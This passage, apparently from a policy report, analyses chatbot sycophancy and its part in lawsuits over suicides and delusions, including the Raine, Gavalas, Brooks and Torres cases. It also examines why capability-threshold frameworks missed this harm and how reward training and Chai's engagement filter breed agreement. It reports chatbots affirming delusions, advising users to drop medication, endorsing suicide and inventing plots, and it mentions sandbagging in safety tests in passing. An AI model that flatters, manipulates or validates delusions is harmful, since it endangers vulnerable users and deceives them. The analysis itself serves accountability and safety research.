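This case also rests on little evidence. The family filed the suit in June 2026, a year after she died, and OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment. Nobody independent appears to have published an analysis of the whole conversation, so it is unclear whether Madison or ChatGPT first suggested she was a prophet. If ChatGPT did, the case moves to step 4. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026) nonetheless classifies the death as harm that the system's use "directly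 led" to. This entry, like the monitor's entry on the Belgian case, is machine-written and adds no evidence.

### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini, 2025

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini app. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious and was his wife, that federal agents were pursuing him, and that he had to carry out a secret plan to free her. As part of the plan, Gavalas allegedly went to a site near Miami International Airport, prepared to cause mass casualties, but found no sign of what Gemini had told him to expect.

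On this account, the chatbot supplied the plot, a place and a reason to act, which puts the case at step 4. Agreement probably still mattered, because Gavalas had to keep believing the story between instructions. But a system that only endorsed what he wrote could not have sent him to a particular place to wait for an event he had never heard of. According to the complaint, Gemini also showed considerable ability by keeping up a long, detailed story and tying it to real places.

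Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, that it had told Gavalas it was an AI, and that it had referred him to a crisis line many times. OpenAI gave a similar answer in the Raine case, with the same gap. If a chatbot tells a man that it is an AI and then goes back to playing his captive wife, he may take the admission as part of the plot.

### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, 2025

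Both of these men survived and gave their conversations to The New York Times, so journalists could follow the delusions from the first message.

Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions. In May 2025 he asked it about the theory that people live in a simulation. Kashmir Hill reported that June that ChatGPT told him he was one of a few souls placed in a false world to wake others from within. He had recently been through a difficult break-up but had no history of mental illness that would explain a break with reality. ChatGPT advised him to give up prescribed medication, take more of another drug and see less of his friends and family. When he asked whether he would survive an act that would certainly have killed him, it told him he would if he believed it completely.

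Torres had asked only about a well-known philosophical idea, and ChatGPT appears to have turned it into a story about him, which is step 4. The advice on drugs is step 3. When he later challenged ChatGPT, it said it had manipulated him and others. This is poor evidence, since the reply may also have been shaped to fit what he now suspected. OpenAI told the newspaper it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

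In the same month, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT persuaded him he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. It then told him the discovery could break the encryption that protects the internet, and he wrote to security agencies to warn them. Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed the transcript and found that he had asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real. It reassured him each time. He finally described the theory to Gemini, which didn't have the earlier conversation, and it replied that the theory was almost certainly false.

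Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, which is more than it needed just to agree with him. ChatGPT filled its replies with formulas, results and applications that he could not check, so most of the case belongs at step 2. The idea that the internet was in danger, which gave him a reason to act urgently, seems to have come from ChatGPT and belongs at step 4. A model too weak to write plausible mathematics might have been less convincing, so this case is poor support for the idea that technical ability doesn't matter.

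Gemini's answer shows how much the conversation history can matter. The reporters asked other chatbots, including a Gemini model, to continue parts of Brooks's conversation, and those chatbots also went along with the theory. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, and his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2025) describe GPT-4o as a defective product.

### Cases that turn on information

Many other incidents belong in a register of chatbot harm but not under agreement. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University after asking ChatGPT practical questions about the attack. The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, but the published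 logs mainly show him getting information. If the full record contains weeks of validation, an assessor should move the case to the agreement category.

The same applies to a killing in Wales in which the user got answers from DeepSeek's chatbot by claiming to be writing a book, and to a young American who died after years of asking ChatGPT about drugs. The dispute over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, is about a different issue. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier, and critics asked why it had not told the police.

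Adding these incidents to the total would greatly overstate the deaths linked to agreement. The four fatal cases described above involve five deaths, including that of Suzanne Adams. The two shootings alone would raise the number to 15, although neither appears to have depended on a chatbot agreeing with anyone over weeks. Including them would also make it harder to choose the right safeguards. Refusing certain questions can limit practical help to an attacker, but it would have done little for Madison, who, by her family's account, needed something to contradict her.

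Some cases involve both agreement and capability. A woman who sued in April 2026 alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former partner's delusions about her and helped him produce false clinical reports, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes her argument that he could not otherwise have written such documents so quickly or in such numbers. The chatbot's agreement may have encouraged him to continue, but much of the damage came from the documents, and writing them depends on capability.

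### The lawsuits as of December 2026

The Raines' suit was the first of many. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more in California. Fortune (2025) reported their claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Four of the seven users had died by suicide, and the other three, including Brooks, were suing over their own injuries. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December. Dupré counted more than two dozen suits over psychological harm and death by July 2026.

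In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate twelve of the California cases, including those of Raine, Brooks and Adams's estate, so that one judge would handle the shared steps before trial. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused the cases until the court system had named that judge. The Raines and Adams's estate had opposed the request, while OpenAI supported it. The judge who granted it made no finding about what ChatGPT had done.

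The long list of suits is weaker evidence than it looks. In the papers filed with the order, the lawyers describe nearly every client with the same phrase, "AI-related delusional disorder". They apply it even to Adam Raine, though the published account of his case describes suicidal thoughts, not delusions. They also give two different ages for one of the dead men. The same two groups brought the first suit against Character.AI, so similar wording across the complaints may reflect the lawyers as much as the conversations. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the coordinated cases combine reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and information about self-harm, so it would be wrong to cite them as twelve examples of harm through agreement.

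In the clearest ruling so far, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate merely because Adams's estate was already suing in state court, as Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT's replies led to Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether they led to her son's suicide. The distinction is also useful to an assessor, who might accept that the chatbot deepened Soelberg's paranoia about his mother without accepting that it contributed to his suicide, or the reverse.

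States have brought a different kind of case, starting with the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Altman, filed on 1 June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. Most of those examples concern information ChatGPT gave users.

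On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated the filings, used the same outside lawyers and repeated long passages across the complaints. Chatbots' agreement with users is more prominent in these suits than in the summary of Florida's case. The states argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also complain about children's data, bad tax advice and AI agents that act against the user's wishes.

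The main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state could probably win on that charge by showing that the claims misled consumers, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. An assessor would therefore learn less about cause from a state's victory than from a verdict for one of the families.

Tech Justice Law, as the project now calls itself, and its partners filed four more private cases on the same day as the states, including one for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The number suggests an intense preoccupation, but it doesn't show whether Mathias or ChatGPT raised the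 subject.

No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT or Gemini caused any of these harms. The Raine, Adams, Soelberg, Madison, Gavalas and Brooks cases also appear to have no public settlement or firm trial date. KQED reported on 1 December 2026 that the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Tally

Two less well-known suits describe chatbot behavior about as close to affirmation alone as Madison's does. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents quote messages in which ChatGPT told him that he was ready and, about two hours before he died, praised him. Michael Lines survived a suicide attempt. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), GPT-4o told him that day that he had made his choice and that this was his moment to let go. In both cases,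 the replies seem to endorse a decision the user had already made, though the excerpts come from the plaintiffs.

| Case | Highest step | Main public evidence | Supports "affirmation alone"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison | 2 (alleged) | Complaint | Closest, if she raised the prophecy first |
| Shamblin | 1 or 2 (alleged) | Complaint with quoted messages | Closest |
| Lines, survived | 1 or 2 (alleged) | Complaint with quoted messages | Closest |
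| Soelberg | 2, arguably 4 | Chats he published himself | In part |
| Brooks, survived | 4, but mostly 2 | Full transcript, read by reporters | In part |
| Stalking case | 3 (alleged) | Complaint | In part |
| Raine | 4, including method information (alleged) | Complaint with chat logs | In part |
| Torres, survived | 4 | Transcript, read by reporters | In small part |
| Gavalas | 4 (alleged) | Complaint | In small part |
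| Florida State University | 3 | Published logs | No |

No case in the table is a confirmed example of severe harm from affirmation alone. The evidence for the three closest cases comes from messages that one side selected. The cases with the fullest records, Brooks and Torres, both reach step 4, which may mean the others would too if outsiders could read the full conversations.

The result depends heavily on how an assessor treats step 2. If elaborating the user's own idea counts as agreement, the Madison, Shamblin and Lines cases qualify on the facts alleged, as does most of what Soelberg published. If it doesn't, Chail may be the best remaining candidate, because his Replika companion mostly expressed approval, but he had planned his attack before he started using it. Juliana Peralta's case is no clearer an example, since the chatbot character opposed her plan.

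Complete logs could change several of these entries. In Madison's case, the first message containing the word "prophet" would be the most informative, because it would show whether ChatGPT had agreed with her belief or introduced it.

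## Check whether capability thresholds would have stopped these systems

The incidents involve systems as different as Chai's six-billion-parameter companion and GPT-4o. An assessor can check whether the rules that developers and lawmakers have written for dangerous models would have stopped either system or forced its maker to change it. If so, the problem may be enforcement. If not, the rules don't cover this kind of harm, and the assessor needs to find out why.

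### How a capability gate works

A capability gate makes the release of a model depend on what the model is able to do. The developer starts from a disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and works out how a model could help to cause it. It then sets the lowest level of ability at which that help would be serious, tests new models against this threshold, and adds safeguards to any model that reaches it. If cᵢ is a model's measured ability in danger area i, and Tᵢ is the threshold there, the rule is:

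release if, in every area i, cᵢ < Tᵢ or the safeguards are sufficient

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deems a model acceptable for release if it reaches none of the framework's capability levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the disasters the framework covers. This is reasonable for biological weapons, since someone who can't culture a virus gains little from a model that can't explain how. But the reasoning fails for a harm that takes almost no ability, because a model could cause it without reaching any of the levels.

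The gate also leaves out the last two factors in the risk formula, hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Google considers how widely it will deploy a model, but mainly once the model has reached one of the levels. A model below every level passes whether it will have a thousand users or a hundred million, and regardless of how vulnerable they are.

### The six-billion-parameter companion

No capability threshold policy existed when the Belgian man was talking to the Chai bot, so the test has to be hypothetical. The press reported his death in March 2023, and Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its own policy, one of the earliest, to September of that year.

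Today's rules would not have covered the bot. Frontier safety frameworks are commitments that a few large developers make about their own models, and Chai had adapted another developer's model. The two main laws on frontier models cover models based on how much computation went into training them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

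A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters, N, by the number of words or parts of words in the training run, D, and then by six. The training run of GPT-J, the model that Chai adapted, covered about 400 billion of them:

6 × N × D = 6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²²

GPT-J's training compute was about 1/700 of the European threshold and 1/7,000 of the Californian one, and Chai's tuning would have added very little. Both laws exclude smaller models deliberately. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it exempts smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules describe them as obligations for providers of the most advanced models. Some states have separate laws on companion chatbots, but those regulate the product and don't set capability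 thresholds for the model.

If an assessor had ignored these limits and tested the bot anyway, it would have passed more comfortably than GPT-4o. A model of this size from 2021 couldn't have run a cyberattack or guided anyone through laboratory work, and it would probably have done badly on a test of political persuasion too. The bot told Pierre that they would live together in paradise, which required no ability that these tests measure.

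### GPT-4o's rating in 2024

GPT-4o did have to pass a capability threshold before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published about three months after the model's launch, gives its ratings in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, meaning the ability to act without supervision. The model's overall rating was the highest of the four. OpenAI could not release a model rated "high" or worse until safeguards had lowered its score to medium.

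In most of OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o fell far short of dangerous capability. Given ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials, it never completed the tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI rated its risk low in every area except persuasion, where the company's Safety Advisory Group recommended "borderline medium" before safeguards. That made the overall rating medium, which still allowed OpenAI to release the model.

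OpenAI tested persuasion by text and by voice. In the text test, people read articles by GPT-4o or talked to it as a chatbot. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved on selected political topics and compared this with the effect of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was in three cases out of twelve, which put it just over the threshold OpenAI had set in advance.

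The voice test involved more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. They heard an audio clip or had a spoken conversation, and OpenAI measured how their hypothetical party preferences changed. GPT-4o's clips were 78% as effective as human clips, and its conversations were 65% as effective as human conversations. A week later, little of the effect remained. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk.

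These tests were the closest GPT-4o came to an assessment of relational influence, but they measured whether one article or one voice conversation changed people's political opinions. That is too little contact for a person to form a relationship with the model. The tests also looked for changes of mind, whereas Soelberg already suspected his mother and ChatGPT confirmed what he thought. A model that changed no one's vote could still confirm such suspicions night after night for someone who had come to regard it as his best friend. A stricter threshold might have led OpenAI to hold GPT-4o back in 2024, but only because of how well the model argued about politics.

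OpenAI noticed that some early testers used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." These instances seemed benign to OpenAI, but it wanted to study how such effects might develop over longer periods. It also recognised that a model able to remember personal details could make people over-reliant and dependent. But it put these observations in a chapter on societal impacts, which had no rating scale and no bearing on the release decision. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the following month.

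### OpenAI drops persuasion, then brings part of it back

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework now tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, and the company decided that persuasion did not meet all five.

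Harm through agreement would have trouble with most of them:

- **Plausible:** there must be a causal path from the model to severe harm. The incidents suggest a path to individual deaths, though no court has confirmed one.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI must be able to test for capabilities that closely track the harm. Researchers can measure how often a model affirms delusions, but this is a rate of behaviour and not a capability.
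- **Severe:** the known deaths are nowhere near thousands.
- **Net new:** the harm must have been impossible, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Replika already had devoted users by then, though nothing like as many as ChatGPT.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people must feel the harm at once, or there must be no feasible way to remedy it. A delusion usually builds over weeks, so in theory someone has time to step in.

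OpenAI also argued that many persuasion problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. It promised to keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional well-being. One critic, Courtney Radsch, a Brookings Institution fellow who works on AI ethics, told Fortune that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for particular groups, such as children and people who know little about AI. Her warning fit the later lawsuits better than OpenAI's own examples, which were mostly about politics.

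Still, the removal of persuasion from the framework does not explain the deaths linked to GPT-4o. Raine died four days before OpenAI published the change. GPT-4o had already passed when the framework still covered persuasion, and its medium rating had no practical effect. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" in the same revision because it had not used them in running the framework. By removing persuasion, OpenAI did give up a published test that could have stopped a much more persuasive model.

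The rules on updates matter more here. The framework applies to a new version of a model only if that version could plausibly reach a threshold, for example because its capabilities have jumped unexpectedly. Later that month, OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that it soon withdrew for being too agreeable. Under this framework, OpenAI has no reason to retest a model that has become more flattering if its hacking and biology scores stay the same. Google similarly reassesses a later version when the model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better.

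OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law and uses alongside the older framework. The new framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. A chatbot that agrees with a frightened man because training rewarded agreement isn't acting strategically or as part of a campaign.

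Manipulation is also the only one of the four risks in this framework without tiers of severity, so a model has no manipulation threshold to reach. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring after release makes sense for influence operations, where investigators can compare many accounts that behave alike. It is less convincing for a single user in a long private conversation, where months may pass before any message looks alarming.

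### Google, Anthropic and the law

Google does have a manipulation threshold. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over a series of interactions, and severe harm would reasonably follow. Apart from the scale, this could describe what happened to Allan Brooks. But Google lists the threshold under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. It too describes this part of its framework as exploratory. Google DeepMind runs manipulation experiments with human participants, so it could learn that a model is persuasive without anyone misusing it. Under the acceptance rule, a result below the threshold would still count in favour of release.

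Google recently added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. So far these cover weapons and models that might escape oversight. The company says it may add others, so it could set a lower level for manipulation without redesigning the framework.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no manipulation threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, so the policy is now less binding even for the dangers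 it covers.

Anthropic deals with manipulation in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet SB 53 and other regulations. The company's December 2025 post introducing the framework did not mention manipulation, but Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* now lists it among the risks covered and describes tiers for assessing them, which are still based on what a model can do.

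European rules come closest to covering the incidents. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition of manipulation is again a poor fit, because it concerns influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions. The public health category is more promising. If a chatbot worsened psychosis in even a small share of hundreds of millions of users, a developer could reasonably treat that as a systemic risk. The developer would then have to decide whether the risk was acceptable and whether to go ahead with the model.

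GPT-4o could have failed this test for the right reason, but OpenAI would have been judging its own model, because under the Code the developer identifies the additional risks and writes the criteria for accepting them. GPT-4o also launched more than a year before the EU published the Code in July 2025.

The Code is much more sensitive to individual harm after release. A developer must report a person's death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must also investigate the causes and use what it learns in later risk assessments. Signatories and the EU's AI Office were still discussing how to apply information from real-world use in July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and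 copyright transparency*.

SB 53 is narrower. The text in ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of four kinds of conduct, which *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, lists as helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, taking actions that would be crimes if a human committed them, and evading the control of a developer or user. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the definition excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

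The Gavalas case comes closest to this definition. If his father's allegations are right, he went to a site near an airport on Gemini's instructions, prepared to cause mass casualties, and more than 50 people could have been hurt at once. Even so, the plot probably wouldn't have counted, because he, not the model, would have carried out the attack. SB 53 wouldn't have blocked Gemini's release in any case, because it makes developers publish their frameworks but doesn't require them to get the state's permission to launch a model.

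### Four reasons a case slips through

| Reason | Rules that contain it | Chai companion | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is out of scope | SB 53, the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, and every company framework (each covers only its maker's models) | Yes | No, under OpenAI's framework; unclear under SB 53, because OpenAI has not published the model's training compute |
| Tests measure ability and ignore propensity | Company thresholds for weapons, hacking and manipulation | Yes | Yes |
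| Deaths are spread out | SB 53 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody is misusing the model | Google's manipulation threshold and OpenAI's examples of manipulation | Yes | Yes, in most of the agreement cases |

Nobody had to test the Chai bot because it was out of scope, but that doesn't explain why capability thresholds missed GPT-4o. The difference between ability and propensity applies to both systems. A capability test measures the most a model can do. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, because an attacker would also try to get the most out of the model. A propensity test would measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary conversations.

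Measuring the most a model can do makes sense for cyberattacks, where one working attack may be enough, but not for agreement. Every fluent chatbot can tell a man that he is right to suspect his sister, so a threshold on the ability to agree would catch either all of them or none. Models do differ in how often they do this. In the *DelusionEval* tests, GPT-5.4 showed delusion-linked behaviour far less often than GPT-4o, yet a capability threshold would subject GPT-5.4 to more scrutiny because it is the more capable model.

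Developers already accept that propensity can matter. OpenAI studies whether its models tend to underperform deliberately in safety tests. Google considers a model's propensities before releasing it if it could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that, as sabotage by an AI becomes harder to rule out, developers gather evidence that their models lack the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". These measures are mainly about humans losing control of AI. The companies could apply the same methods to a model that tells users what they want to hear, although measuring how often it does this over months of conversation is harder than finding one bad reply.

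It also matters whether deaths are counted per incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes in a year, SB 53 would treat them as 60 incidents with one death each, all far below its limit, while a single attack that killed 51 people would exceed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires far more deaths but doesn't say that they must happen in one incident, so thousands of scattered suicides could count as severe harm under it. They would still have to meet the other criteria, including the one about instantaneous or irremediable harm.

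Rules about misuse are designed for cases where someone uses the model against other people, but in most of these incidents the person hurt was the user. Chail was closer to a threat actor, since he had planned an attack before he started using the chatbot Sarai, but its replies expressed approval and didn't give him the means to carry out the attack. OpenAI also considers cases in which a misaligned model causes harm by itself, and one could argue that a chatbot that endorses a delusion is misaligned, because its maker didn't want it to do that. But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment only once the model reaches a threshold in an area such as hacking.

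Because the reasons overlap, fixing only one would change little. If SB 53 covered small models, it would apply to the Chai bot, but the bot would still pass. If California added up deaths over a year, developers would have to estimate how many deaths result from a behaviour their capability tests don't measure.

### The case for narrow frameworks

Developers can reply that their frameworks were never meant to cover these harms. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Google describes its framework as one part of a wider set of safety practices.

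There is a good argument for this division of labour. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread, and the first attack might kill millions of people, so the developer has to act before releasing the model. Harm through agreement happens one person at a time, and each case gives the developer a chance to notice and change the model. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its over-agreeable update within days. Morrin's criticism of short scripted tests also implies that tests before release may be a poor guide to how a person and a chatbot will interact over several months. A release gate that covered every serious harm might block useful models for weak reasons, or become a checklist that nobody took seriously.

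The argument is convincing for biological weapons, but less so as a reason to have no gate for relational harm, because it depends on developers noticing the harm and responding in time. The April update was easy to notice because it made the chatbot flatter everybody at once. But GPT-4o had been available for 15 months when the Raines sued, and most of the known cases became public through families, journalists and lawyers. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's own system flagged their son's messages while the conversations continued. Reversing an update does not undo any deaths that happened before the reversal.

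The defence also relies on other policies to cover lesser harms. Such a policy could replace a threshold only if it could stop a release.

Usage policies can't do this, because they set rules for customers. A company can close the account of someone who breaks them, but a lonely person who confides in a chatbot every night hasn't broken any. Managers can learn about a problem from research on societal impacts without being obliged to act, as was the case with OpenAI's 2024 comments on emotional reliance. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but it can still sell a model that doesn't meet that description.

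In May 2025, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, including problems with a model's personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Both changes concern what a model tends to do, and they apply even to a model far below any weapons threshold. They weaken the claim that OpenAI's release process ignores relational harm, though they came too late for the people who used GPT-4o in 2024 and early 2025.

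The EU AI Act contains a stronger tool than the Code of Practice, a ban on certain manipulative systems and systems that exploit vulnerable people, whatever their technical ability. *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, covers systems that have either the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It also counts harms that build up over time. The ban avoids all four problems in the table. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot distorted the person's behaviour and that significant harm was likely, and nobody appears to have established this for GPT-4o or the Chai bot.

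OpenAI's behaviour tests can therefore influence a release, and perhaps stop one, but the company does not appear to have published an emotional reliance score that would block a release. It does write down its capability thresholds in advance, although its leadership can reject the advice of the group that applies them. If OpenAI released a model that did badly on emotional reliance, outsiders could see the result and criticise the decision, but they couldn't point to a rule the company had broken.

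## How agreement is trained in and how it changes a belief

The Chai bot and GPT-4o had little in common technically, but the companies behind them both used customers' reactions to decide how the chatbot should reply. This can make a chatbot more agreeable without making it more capable, so capability tests may miss the change. Much of the work on whether that agreement then changes what a person believes is theoretical so far.

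### Why rewarding approval can produce agreement

A developer who wants replies that people like usually trains a reward model, a second program that predicts how well people would receive a reply. The developer can then adjust the chatbot to write more high-scoring replies, or leave it unchanged, have it write several drafts, and show the user only the one with the best score. With either method, the user sees more of whatever high-scoring replies have in common, including agreement if people reward it.

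Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the first method.) Suppose a user has said something false, and replies that agree score *d* points more than replies that correct the mistake. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another, training has this effect:

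odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β*d*)

Here β measures how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores. A chatbot that agreed with the false claim 20% of the time before training would agree 40% of the time afterwards if β*d* were 1, and 65% of the time if it were 2. If replies that correct the claim score higher, *d* is negative, and the same training makes the chatbot less likely to agree.

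Choosing among drafts works similarly. If each draft has a 20% chance of agreeing with the user, and an agreeing draft is always chosen over one that corrects the user, then with four drafts the user sees agreement 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time.

The result therefore depends on whether real reward models score agreement higher than correction. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and had public reward models score them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of drafts made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

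So training on feedback doesn't always lead to agreement. But a correction had a fair chance of being preferred here because raters could check the answers to these questions, which they couldn't do with a man's claim that his sister has been moving things in his flat.

People's preferences are part of the cause. In 2023, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person may hold the mistaken belief that the reply agrees with. They have not tested this, but users who click a thumbs-up button are normally rating replies to their own messages.

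### Chai's filter, 2023

Chai found a way to do without raters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a system that treated what users did next as a verdict on each reply. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model also involved in the Belgian case. The researchers had tuned it on novels, because ordinary conversation made it bland. The most successful version of the system worked like this:

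1. The researchers collected millions of conversations from the app, each cut off after one of the chatbot's replies.
2. They labelled that reply good if the user sent at least two more messages and did not press the button for a different answer. Otherwise they labelled it bad.
3. They trained a reward model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. This model was a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the chatbot.
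4. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot produced four drafts, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

Chai tested the filter by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without it. To measure retention, or how many people come back, it followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. The filter raised the share still using the app on day 30 by 30.3%. The paper's abstract also reports conversations up to 70% longer, although the largest gain the paper details for the filter alone is about 51%. All these figures are relative to the chatbot without the filter. Chai did not publish the retention rate itself, so it is unclear how many extra people stayed.

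Keeping people talking and bringing them back turned out to be partly different goals. A filter trained only on whether the conversation continued lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. One trained only on whether users asked for a different answer lengthened conversations by just 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Filters trained on users' star ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. Users' behavior was a better guide than their ratings to what would keep them talking.

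The paper measured engagement, not agreement. A reply can hold someone's attention by agreeing, flirting, asking a question or stopping at an exciting moment, and Chai's labels don't distinguish between these. The paper doesn't show that the filter made the bot agree with the Belgian man, or even that the filter chose the replies he saw.

A reply was labelled bad if the user stopped writing after it, whatever the reason. This matters for vulnerable users because a reply that persuaded a distressed person to go to bed or ring a friend would have received the same label as a dull one.

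Chai's results also show that the filter depended little on technical ability. Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5. A company with a weak model and many users is therefore well placed to make its chatbot more engaging.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

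OpenAI's over-agreeable version of GPT-4o reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

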